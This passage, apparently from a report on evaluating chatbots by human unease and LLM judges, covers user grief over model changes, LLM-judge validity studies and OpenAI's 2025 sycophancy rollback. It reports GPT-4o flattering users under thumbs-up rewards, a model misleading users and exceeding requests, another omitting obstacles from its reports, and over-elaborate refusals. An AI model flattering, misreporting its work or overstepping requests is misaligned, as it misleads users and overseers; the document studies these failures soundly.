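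This distress is itself a harm. Someone who can't sleep because a companion has vanished is worse off, whether or not the companion was good for them. De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI can give people a sense of security and isn't a problem in itself, but that it leaves them vulnerable to a company's decisions. A company may be right to make an update and still owe users some care in how it does so, just as a clinic that stops prescribing a risky drug still has to think about the patients who depend on it.

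The posts can't show whether an update did more good than harm. A teenager who no longer receives sexual messages is unlikely to post about it, and so is a user who gets franker advice. The percentages are also of posts rather than people, so a few very upset users could have written many of the posts. De Freitas points out that the researchers detected language rather than clinical symptoms, and that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than most.

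OpenAI had announced its update in advance, and the rise was smaller. The warning may explain the difference, but so may the fact that Replika's users had signed up for an intimate relationship, while most people use ChatGPT for other things. Two updates are too few to separate these explanations.

### Testing the complaint about lost empathy

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o. Thousands of users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and many said the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this complaint in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 difficult conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to a chatbot. The researchers ran each conversation five times with each of three OpenAI models, and an LLM judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six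 qualities.

| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in crisis recognition and in avoiding unsafe advice were statistically significant, but the differences in empathy were not. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm described acute distress. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-5-mini did worse at avoiding unsafe advice, especially in the conversation about panic attacks, where it scored 7.64 and GPT-4o scored 9.68.

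On these scores, GPT-4o, the model that users mourned, was more likely to miss a crisis. A user in crisis may not notice, because the reply still feels warm. But GPT-4o was also more careful with advice, so the protesters didn't simply prefer the more dangerous model.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, and that users remembered its occasional unusual insights. The empathy scores give this idea little support, because they varied only slightly more for GPT-4o than for GPT-5-mini, and varied most for o4-mini, which nobody campaigned to save. The researchers reply that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini.

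There are also reasons to doubt that empathy stayed the same. The judge gave all three models a median of 9 for empathy, which left little room for a difference to appear. No human expert scored the replies, and one of the researchers founded the company that owns the scoring tool. The study tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, so many protesters may have been comparing GPT-4o with a different model from the one tested.

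The protesters may also have meant something that an empathy score doesn't measure. A patient whose doctor retires can miss her badly even if the new doctor is just as kind. If users missed a familiar voice, they were right that something was gone but may have been wrong to call it empathy. Their distress was good evidence that they had lost something, though it didn't reliably show which quality of the model had changed.

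### The dispute over repugnance

Some philosophers think that a strong reaction can be a good guide even when nobody can explain it. The American bioethicist Leon Kass defended this view in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning. He argued that nearly everyone is horrified by consensual incest between a father and daughter, or by eating human flesh, and that people who can't fully justify their horror don't conclude that it is mistaken. In crucial cases, he wrote, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it".

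Kass conceded that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. His view is easiest to defend as a claim about who has the burden of proof. Suppose a company offers a chatbot that imitates a dead man and sends his daughter birthday messages. The messages comfort her, but the rest of the family is appalled and can't say why. On Kass's view, their reaction counts against the product before anyone has identified a harm, and the company should have to answer it.

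Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, argued in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust is an especially bad guide to law. In her account, disgust is about contamination and expresses a wish to distance ourselves from our own animal bodies and mortality. People have repeatedly projected it onto groups that had done them no harm, such as Jews, women and gay men, by describing them as dirty or foul. She contrasts disgust with anger at a wrong, which involves a belief that somebody has caused an injury. Other people can examine whether that belief is true.

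Applying Nussbaum's approach to the birthday messages would mean asking why relatives are appalled by them. If they think the company is exploiting the daughter's grief, someone can investigate whether it is. If the messages only seem unclean to them, their feeling is no reason to stop her from receiving them.

Creepiness is less open to Nussbaum's objection than disgust is, because it concerns a possible threat, and people can sometimes find out whether the threat exists. But McAndrew and Koehnke's participants associated creepy people with features such as greasy hair and bulging eyes, which a harmless person can also have. Judging that person creepy because of their looks is close to the unfairness that worries Nussbaum.

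Guilt may be more useful than either. Danielle Hass, a consumer researcher quoted in Boston 25 News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?*, found that people felt guilty about using AI to write personal messages mainly because it seemed dishonest. She is glad they do, and thinks guilt shows people when they have wronged someone. Her claim resembles Kass's, except that this feeling comes with a reason. A person can ask whether their partner would feel deceived, and the partner might not if the two have different native languages and both know AI is helping.

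In a 2000 study of whether moral feelings depend on reasons, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most students condemned the act, and many still did after the interviewer had answered their objections. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. Kass trusts this sort of reaction, but critics cite it as evidence that people invent reasons for what they already feel.

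Edward Royzman and colleagues reported in 2015 that many participants didn't believe the statement in the story that nobody was harmed. If so, their feeling was connected with harm, because they were judging the risks such an act usually carries. They had good reason to doubt a story in which none of those risks came about.

Disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell, appears to have little effect on moral judgment. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 50 studies in 2015 and found a very small effect, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to favor positive results. This is mildly reassuring for rating projects, because it suggests that unpleasant surroundings won't make raters much harsher. It doesn't show whether disgust at the output itself is a good guide to harm.

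Research on expertise provides the most useful evidence for safety testing. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust when the situation contains regular clues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. They describe nurses who sensed that a premature baby was developing a serious infection before blood tests confirmed it, often without being able to say at first how they knew.

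Kass is therefore right that a feeling can be reliable before anyone can explain it. But the nurses learned from what happened to the babies. Chatbot testers rarely find out what happened to the user, so they have little chance to learn which kinds of unease to trust. Developers could change this by telling testers about later complaints and injuries linked to replies they judged.

### Which boxes a feeling-based test can detect

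A developer who asks only how outputs feel learns which ones make people uneasy, but not which ones are harmful. The test can find harmful outputs that make people uneasy, but it also flags harmless ones that do, and it misses harmful outputs that don't make anyone uneasy.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 chatbot replies are harmful. Testers feel uneasy about 30 of the harmful replies and 95 of the harmless ones, so they flag 125 replies, of which only 24% are harmful. The flags are still useful, because a specialist can read all 125 replies and pick out the 30 harmful ones.

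The other 20 harmful replies are among the 875 that bothered nobody. If the specialist checks a random 100 of these, they will find only two or three harmful ones on average, and there is about a 9% chance that the sample will contain none. Hiring more testers won't help much if the harmful replies are pleasant, because the new testers will probably enjoy them too. The developer needs another way to look for harm, such as counting how often a chatbot sides with users when other people think they are in the wrong.

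The result also depends on whose feelings the developer records. After the Replika update, a tester would probably have found a polite refusal to roleplay unremarkable. Users grieved because it contrasted with months of earlier conversations, which the tester had never had.

Users who sent messages in Claude's words sometimes regretted it soon afterwards, so asking for feedback the next day may reveal harm that a thumbs-up button misses. Next-day feedback would be less likely to reveal false beliefs, which can remain satisfying for as long as people hold them.

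Researchers can also tell people what they didn't know and ask again. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, a 2026 study of manipulative chatbots, participants rated the accuracy, bias and helpfulness of the advice they had received and said whether they planned to act on it. They then learned that the chatbot had a hidden incentive and answered the same questions again. A large drop in the ratings would suggest that people had been content only because they were uninformed. The method works only when the researchers already know what the chatbot was hiding.

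## Whether language models can predict human discomfort

A developer can't afford to have people rate how uneasy each of 100,000 chatbot replies makes them. An LLM judge is a cheaper substitute. The developer sends a language model a conversation transcript and a question, such as "How uncomfortable did the user feel, from 1 to 5?", and the model returns a number, often with a sentence or two of reasoning.

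Using language models instead of human raters can save a lot of time and money. In *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (Irfan, Miniota and colleagues, 2024), three doctoral researchers spent four hours agreeing on what each point of the scale meant, then eight days rating how much people enjoyed talking to a robot in 174 minutes of video. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 640,000 emotion judgments from language models for about $400. Using an LLM judge also spares human raters from reading toxic text, which many of them find affects their wellbeing.

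Microsoft's red team argued that judging whether an output feels uncomfortable takes emotional intelligence, which only people can provide. Researchers can test this claim by comparing a model's discomfort scores with what people report feeling. A model doesn't have to feel uneasy to predict discomfort, just as a dentist can predict that an injection will hurt without feeling it. A fair test would also measure how well people predict one another's discomfort, because they often misjudge each other's feelings too.

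### Twenty-five conversations with a robot

*When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, published in June 2026, compares models' scores with people's own reports. It reuses conversations that Irfan and colleagues recorded, in which 25 older adults in Sweden each talked for about seven minutes with a robot that ran on GPT-3.5. The participants then rated from 1 to 5 how satisfying, fun, interesting and strange they found the conversation.

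The researchers translated the transcripts into English with Google Translate and gave them to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In each prompt, they told the model that it was the robot and asked it to judge the human. For example, they changed "I enjoyed talking with the robot" to "The human appeared to enjoy talking with me". Every model rated every conversation five times.

The table shows how closely the models' scores followed people's. The researchers reversed the strangeness ratings so that a high number meant comfort.

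| Quality | Compared with | Correlation across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Participants' own ratings | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| Satisfaction | Participants' own ratings | 0.18 to 0.65 |
| Interest | Participants' own ratings | 0.34 to 0.67 |
| Comfort | Participants' own ratings | −0.44 to −0.67 |
| Overall quality | Average of three experts' ratings | −0.21 to −0.33 (not significant) |

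The negative figures for comfort mean that the models tended to give higher comfort scores to people who reported less comfort. Yet the scores hardly changed when the researchers ran the same model again, with consistency of 0.82 out of 1 for GPT-3.5, about 0.95 for the two versions of GPT-4o and at least 0.99 for the two Claude models. The researchers had set the models to answer with very little randomness, which makes repeated answers similar whether they are right or wrong.

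Taken at face value, the comfort scores have high reliability but very low validity. Running the judge twice and comparing its scores would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers think people show enjoyment in what they say but often keep a sense of strangeness to themselves. They identified seven participants who found the conversation both enjoyable and strange, and the models rated all seven as comfortable. These participants often expressed curiosity and surprise about talking to a robot, which the models apparently classified as positive.

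The researchers also tried the method in live conversations between four members of their lab and Nao, a small humanoid robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each conversation lasted about eight minutes. The person and the model separately rated each turn and then the whole conversation. At the end, people rated strangeness 3.50 on average and the model rated it 1.25.

Nearly all of that gap came from two people who had talked with the robot about souls and consciousness. Both rated strangeness at the maximum of 5, while the model rated it 1. One of them had raised their rating from 2 to 5 over four turns, while the model's stayed at 2. The model did better with a participant who eventually told the robot, "I don't want to talk to you." The model's strangeness rating rose from 1 to 3 and its enjoyment rating fell from 4 to 2, so it could respond to discomfort that a person stated.

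### Whether the minus sign is a scoring mistake

The comfort result depends on one statement rated by 25 people. The weakest correlation was −0.44, but with a sample that small, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.71 to −0.05. All five models rated the same people, so their results don't independently confirm one another. The translation may also have removed hints of unease that were clear in Swedish.

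A scoring mistake could also have produced the negative sign. If the researchers forgot to reverse the participants' strangeness ratings, or reversed them twice, a correlation of 0.67 would come out as −0.67.

Some of the published figures suggest such a mistake. After reversing the strangeness scores, Irfan and colleagues found that the participants' four ratings moved together (Cronbach's alpha of 0.84), so people who enjoyed the conversation generally found it less strange. The 2026 study argues that the models confused engagement with comfort, but a model that did this and still tracked enjoyment well should have got comfort roughly right in this group. The human experts' enjoyment scores correlated at 0.42 with the reversed strangeness ratings.

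The researchers also tried VADER, a much simpler program that scores text by its positive and negative words. It did nearly as well as the best language model on enjoyment (0.67), and its correlation with comfort was also negative (−0.27), though not significantly. If two such different methods both correlate negatively with comfort, the cause may be the participants' scores rather than how language models process a conversation.

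Another check used 96 invented conversations ranging from happy to hostile. The models' scores on the strangeness item were exactly opposite to how happy the conversations were, and the researchers count this as the same failure. But if a high score meant "strange", a good judge should score the hostile conversations highest.

The page for the *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES) Dataset* (2024) gives the statement as "It felt strange talking to the robot" and doesn't specify whether the file contains reversed scores. Someone could easily have read the scores in the wrong direction, though there is no proof that anyone did. Checking the file against the original questionnaires and repeating the calculation would show whether this happened. If so, the models predicted comfort about as well as they predicted interest, and the seven people they supposedly misread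 may have been comfortable.

A slip in the scale's direction wouldn't explain why the models overestimated people's comfort. The participants' average comfort was 3.00, the middle of the scale, so reversing the scale would not change it. The models' average was 0.92 points higher. The live trial compared strangeness ratings directly, so such a slip would not affect its gap either, although that gap comes mostly from two people. The models therefore probably underestimate strangeness, but it is doubtful that they rank people in reverse order.

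The ratings of overall quality are a safer example of reliability without validity. The models gave consistent scores each time, but these had no significant relationship with the experts' scores. The comparison is still a little unfair, because the experts had watched the videos and the models had only the text.

### Predicting the average reaction

Other researchers have found much closer agreement. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) repeated three studies of people's views about robots, with language models in place of the human participants. In one, GPT-4 read descriptions of scenes, such as a robot knocking a box off a table, and rated responses the robot might make, such as apologising, explaining itself or asking for help. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.82 on average.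 In another, it rated how desirable, intentional and surprising it was for a robot nurse to bring a sick boy a big present, along with other acts, and the correlation was 0.83.

*When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* suggests that models agree with people more when they judge as outside observers than when they play the robot. Its checks give little support for this, since changing or removing the robot's persona made no significant difference. A more likely reason for the higher agreement in Wachowiak and colleagues' study is that the task was easier. GPT-4 had to predict the average answer of many people, and averaging cancels out much of the difference between individuals. In the robot study, the models had to predict how one particular person had felt.

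A developer might want a language model to predict how uneasy a companion app's message "I'm always with you" makes people on average, how much their reactions vary, or how it affected one bereaved woman who replied only "thanks". A model can be good at one of these predictions and poor at another.

Language models are best at predicting people's average ratings, but the high correlations come from questions about manners and surprise, not discomfort. GPT-4 also tended to give higher ratings than people did. In the third study that Wachowiak and colleagues repeated, no model predicted well how people's judgments change when a robot, rather than a human, does something. This could be a serious weakness in a model used to judge creepiness, since people may find a sentence kind when a friend says it but unsettling when a machine does.

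Inoshita and colleagues compared smaller, cheaper models' ratings of the emotions in written sentences with people's ratings on five-point scales. Correlations with people's average ratings ranged from 0.49 to 0.67 for how pleasant the emotion was, but only from 0.19 to 0.34 for how intense it was. A model with this weakness might detect that a reply is unpleasant but fail to distinguish mild unease from alarm. However, the raters were identifying emotions in the text, which readers can do without feeling those emotions themselves.

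Developers often want to compare whole models rather than single replies. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared people's and LLM judges' ratings of text from 25 models. The two groups' ratings of responsiveness correlated at 0.59. The models' answers to a questionnaire about themselves correlated much more strongly with the LLM judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18), and the length and formatting of the replies didn't explain this. The LLM judges may share assumptions with the models they rate, in which case adding more LLM judges wouldn't correct the error.

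### Predicting how much people disagree

A model can accurately predict the average reaction to a reply but miss a small group that finds it deeply upsetting. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can predict the full spread of a group's answers. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and the DICES ratings of chatbot safety. The researchers tell the model that it is a group of people, such as American crowdworkers, and ask what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

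The score compares the model's error with the error of an even guess, which gives every answer the same percentage:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / even guess's error)

The error is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the prediction to match what people chose. Suppose 70% of raters call a reply safe and 30% call it unsafe. An even guess of 50% each has an error of 20%. A model that predicts 62% and 38% has an error of 8% and scores 60. A model that predicts 95% and 5% has an error of 25% and scores −25, even though it correctly predicts what the majority thinks. (The benchmark itself uses the even guess's average error across each dataset.)

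The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models did worse than an even guess. The models' errors on the DICES safety ratings were near the middle of the 20 datasets after adjusting for how much people disagreed. Errors were largest for ratings of how funny jokes are, where even the best models often did worse than an even guess. This is worrying for predicting creepiness, because finding a joke funny is probably the closest thing in the benchmark to an emotional reaction.

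Hu and colleagues also compared models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. This training improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but made them worse where people were most divided. The researchers think this is because the training rewards a model for giving a single best answer. If so, an LLM judge will be least reliable on the replies that raters disagree about, which are often the ones a developer most needs to understand.

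Telling a model to answer as a particular group didn't help either. On questions chosen because groups answered them differently, scores fell by an average of 9.91 points when the prompt specified how religious the group was, and by 1.24 when it specified gender. Hu and colleagues warn that replacing participants with simulations could also deny marginalised communities a say in decisions that affect them.

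Inoshita and colleagues asked each model about each Reddit comment 40 times and checked whether its answers varied more on comments that people had labelled differently. The correlation was only 0.20 to 0.24, so variation in a model's answers only weakly predicted disagreement among people. Running one model 40 times is a poor substitute for asking 40 people, because the model's answers vary by chance rather than because of different experiences and tastes.

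An older and much smaller model, which other developers had trained on people's labels for this kind of comment, reached 0.47. A company with many answers from its own raters might therefore do better by training a model on them than by prompting a general chatbot. Each comment had only three to five human labels, so even a very good predictor would have scored below 1.

Newer models can probably beat these scores. Hu and colleagues found that larger models generally made better predictions, and that scores on their benchmark correlated strongly with scores on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Letting a model reason for longer before answering made little difference.

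### Predicting what one person leaves unsaid

Human experts also struggle to tell how one person feels. The three researchers who watched the Swedish videos gave each conversation an overall enjoyment score. Those scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with how much fun participants said they had, while the language models' enjoyment scores had a correlation of up to 0.72. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts weren't trying to predict how participants would rate their fun and the two studies calculated correlation differently. Still, the experts could see people's faces and hear their voices, while the models had only a translated transcript.

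The experts often disagreed about what they saw. When one participant laughed, one expert scored the moment 5 for great enjoyment, while another saw frustration and scored it 2. Another participant talked about UFOs and seemed uncomfortable when the robot kept asking why they believed in them. This participant asked twice to change the subject, fidgeted and looked over at the researchers, but later rated the conversation highly for enjoyment. Irfan and colleagues suspect that the participant wanted to please them or avoid being judged. If so, a model that perfectly predicted the questionnaire answers would have been wrong about how this person felt.

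*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) tests whether models of how observers label emotion in speech can also predict what speakers report feeling. Agreement between the predictions and the speakers' reports was close to zero for how worked up the speakers felt and about 0.3 for how pleasant the feeling was. Agreement on pleasantness rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for recordings that mattered personally to the speaker. People may show their feelings more clearly when a subject matters to them, so a moment of unease at a chatbot's odd phrase may show much less.

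Microsoft's claim is therefore too broad if it means that people always judge someone else's feelings better than a model can. It is stronger as a claim about testers' own reactions, because a tester can report unease they haven't expressed elsewhere, while an LLM judge has to infer a user's unease from what the user wrote. If the user wrote only "thanks", the developer has to ask how they felt.

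A developer could instead simulate the user. One model might play a woman whose mother died last month, talk to the chatbot under test, and then report how the conversation made her feel. This would produce thousands of conversations without upsetting anyone, but the reported feelings would still be a language model's predictions.

Simulated users' feelings may also be easier to judge than those of real users. In the robot study, GPT-4o wrote 96 conversations with users who were happy, neutral, frustrated or hostile, and every model's scores put those moods in the right order on four of the five qualities. The same models were much less accurate with the 25 real people. A model told to play a frustrated user will usually write like one, but the two lab members who found Nao extremely strange still talked with interest about souls. A judge that does well with simulated users could still miss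 discomfort like theirs.

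## How testers' unease enters decisions to release a model

When testers report that a model makes them uneasy, someone has to decide whether to delay its launch. OpenAI later explained how it made that decision about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks a new version had to go through. Offline evaluations ran the model on fixed sets of questions to measure its personality and skills such as maths and coding. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered deliberate misuse. In A/B tests, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

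OpenAI also ran what it informally calls a "vibe check". Experienced model designers, who knew the company's written behaviour guidelines well, talked to the model and judged whether it felt helpful and respectful. The check was meant to catch problems that the automated tests and A/B tests might miss, and it relied partly on the designers' taste.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed OpenAI's decision for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 of its current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and ran A/B tests on the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Users liked the replies of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the Model Behavior team, which ran the vibe check, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations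 going and praised users extravagantly.

OpenAI later wrote that it had to choose whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It began the release on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on April 27, OpenAI reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On April 28, it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

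That version, known as GG, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the model too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI withdrew it in February 2026.

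Accounts differ on how specific the warning was, which matters because managers can overrule a vague feeling more easily than a named fault with examples. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion was never included in the formal test results.

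### How thumbs-up ratings can reward flattery

OpenAI had also changed how it trained the model for this update. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, the developer scores them using reward signals, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI combines several signals, including ones for correctness, safety and following its guidelines. This time it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

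The invented scores below show how such a signal could change the model's behaviour. A user asks about a weak business idea, and the model writes one frank reply and one flattering reply.

| Reply | Main score | Thumbs score | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

Training favours the frank reply at 20% and the flattering one at 40%, with the switch at about 29%. This happens even though nobody has decided that flattery is good and the frank reply still gets the higher main score.

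OpenAI thinks the thumbs signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

The A/B tests couldn't provide an independent check on this, because they also relied partly on thumbs ratings. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it during testing too. Sharma and colleagues later found a similar problem with Claude, whose users gave above-average ratings to conversations that might have distorted their beliefs. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The vibe check was valuable mainly because the testers were not scoring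 the model by how much they enjoyed its praise.

### The promise to block launches

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with personality, deception, reliability or hallucination (making things up) "based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions before release and to add tests for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on such tests was already under way, and that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

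Since then, OpenAI has turned some of its worries about users' feelings into tests. In October 2025 it published the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to GPT-5's safety report. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. It also created new test conversations about mental health and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Language models grade the replies, so these tests measure whether a reply breaks OpenAI's policy, not how a person felt on reading it. By September 2026, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI was also testing for emotional reliance among users under 18 and required new models to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use them widely.

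Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model because of its behaviour. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, misled users about its actions and went beyond what they had asked for. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks.

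The cancellation fulfils part of the promise, since OpenAI gave up a capable product because of how it behaved. But internal evaluations had measured that product's deception, whereas in April 2025 the evaluations looked good and only the testers objected. The cancellation therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would now side with its testers when they object to a model that evaluates well.

A measured decline in behaviour does not always stop a launch. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, although it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives similar results for the two models on most other alignment tests. OpenAI evidently weighs such declines against other results, and it would presumably treat a tester's unease the same way.

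Anthropic has published some staff impressions alongside its scores. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released only to selected organisations in April 2026, has a new, largely qualitative section on what the model is like to use. According to *Section 7*, a summary of that section, Anthropic offers the observations as illustration, not evidence. The company also gave the model internal Slack discussions about it and asked it to describe its own habits. In a later card, for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic mentions a tendency towards over-elaborate refusals alongside its safety results.

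Testers' published impressions help outsiders understand a model, but they don't show how much weight the company gave them. If testers' unease did stop a release, the public might never find out, because companies don't have to announce models they decide not to release.

### One true warning

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. The testers were right in this case, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how often they had felt that a version was off when nothing was wrong with it. This case therefore doesn't show that developers should always side with their testers.

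OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A team that tossed a coin to decide whether to object to each update would have had a 50% chance of objecting to the bad one, and a team that objected to all five would have been certain to. Asking testers afterwards is a poor way to find out how often they objected, because people tend to remember the warnings that came true and forget the ones that didn't.

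A warning can be worth acting on even if it is probably false. If delaying a good update does a tenth as much damage as releasing a bad one, delay is the better choice whenever the warning has more than a one in eleven chance (about 9%) of being right. The damage from a delay depends on its length, and a few days would have been enough to send HH some bad business ideas and compare its answers with those of an older version. OpenAI could have postponed the launch while someone investigated the complaint, although it describes its choice as one between launching and withholding the update.

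However, delaying an update can leave people using a model with dangerous behaviour that the update would correct. If testers dislike a new version because it is colder, a complaint many users had about GPT-5, their unease could delay a safety improvement.

In an earlier case, OpenAI investigated testers' emotional reactions. In 2024, outside red teamers tried ChatGPT's new voice mode, which sighed and paused for breath. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the testers thanked the chatbot more often than usual and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and had 981 people use the chatbot daily for a month.

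Voice mode made no difference to people's mental and social outcomes. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst outcomes on average, though this doesn't show that heavy use was the cause, since lonely people may talk to it more. The testers' fondness was evidence of a real issue, emotional attachment, but the voice doesn't seem to have been the cause. If the company had removed the voice because of those goodbyes, it might have mistakenly thought it had solved the problem.

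### Keeping a record of unease

A developer could find out how far to trust its testers by recording their warnings and checking them against what happens later. A tester might warn, for example, that a new version seems too eager to please.

1. **Log the feeling before launch.** The tester records the date, the version and how strong the feeling was, and does so before seeing any A/B results. Testers who feel nothing record that too, because otherwise nobody can tell how common unease is.
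2. **Ask for an example and a reason.** The tester attaches the conversation and writes, for instance, "It called my café idea visionary and didn't mention rent." A report that says only that the model feels off would fit almost any later complaint, much as a horoscope fits almost any week.
3. **Have a second tester try to reproduce it.** This person receives the old and new versions without labels and doesn't know which one caused concern.
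4. **Turn it into a test.** Staff write a few hundred prompts containing weak plans and count how often each version points out the main flaw.
5. **Compare it with later incidents.** After launch, someone who didn't write the report checks it against complaints, injuries and rollbacks.

The second step could do harm if the developer applies it too strictly. The nurses Kahneman and Klein described often couldn't explain at first why a baby worried them. A developer should therefore also log reports that give no reason, and compare how often they and the explained reports prove right. If the rates are similar, managers will have no good grounds for dismissing a tester who can't say what is wrong.

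A second tester's failure to reproduce a problem also proves little unless they try many times. If a model flatters people in one reply out of ten, a tester who collects ten replies has a 35% chance of seeing no flattery at all. It takes 29 replies to reduce that chance below 5%.

After a year, the developer's log of testers' unease might contain 60 reports, 15 of which led to changes before launch. If nine of the other 45 matched a later incident, a fifth of the warnings the developer didn't act on proved correct. If there were 30 incidents in total, the testers foresaw 30% of them. The developer would then know that unease is worth investigating but can't replace other tests.

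These figures leave out the 15 reports that led to changes, which were probably among the most convincing. When a developer fixes or cancels something, it never learns what would have happened otherwise. If the suspected fault is mild enough, the developer could learn a little by giving the unaltered version to a few informed adult volunteers and asking them the next day how they felt and what they did. It couldn't ethically do this with a version that seems to encourage self-harm, so the most serious warnings will always be the hardest to check.

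The log would also show who raised each concern and when, which might have settled the disagreement over the Slack channel. A company facing lawsuits may not want to keep a log for that reason. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) notes that non-disclosure agreements already hide much of red teamers' work from researchers. Outsiders would learn more from even a yearly count of warnings, and of how many came true, than from a few memorable stories.

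### What the work does to testers

A log depends on people who keep noticing things, and the work can hurt them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* discusses compassion fatigue among red teamers and argues that they differ from content moderators because they help make the disturbing material they review. For example, they adopt the coded language of white supremacists to see whether a model will produce racist text, then document the result and start again. The paper's term for this is "interactional labor".

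Knowing that the other party is a machine may not fully protect testers from distress. *When Testing AI Tests Us* cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. They knew she wasn't real but showed physical signs of stress. These signs were weaker but still present when she communicated only by text.

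Red teamers have reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness. Some also describe moral injury, a lasting shame or guilt over doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. These reports show that the work can cause serious distress, but not how often it does. *When Testing AI Tests Us* bases much of its argument on comparisons with soldiers, slaughterhouse workers and moderators, whose jobs differ from red teaming in many ways. Participants in one of Anthropic's red-teaming projects felt positive about their tasks.

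Red teamers' employment terms probably affect how they cope. Zhang and colleagues note that red teamers include permanent employees, contracted experts, volunteers and crowdworkers. An employee may have health insurance and a colleague to talk to, while a crowdworker may have neither and may lose pay by stopping. This could also distort the results, since people who can't afford to stop have a reason to play down their distress.

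### Testing for stereotypes about oneself

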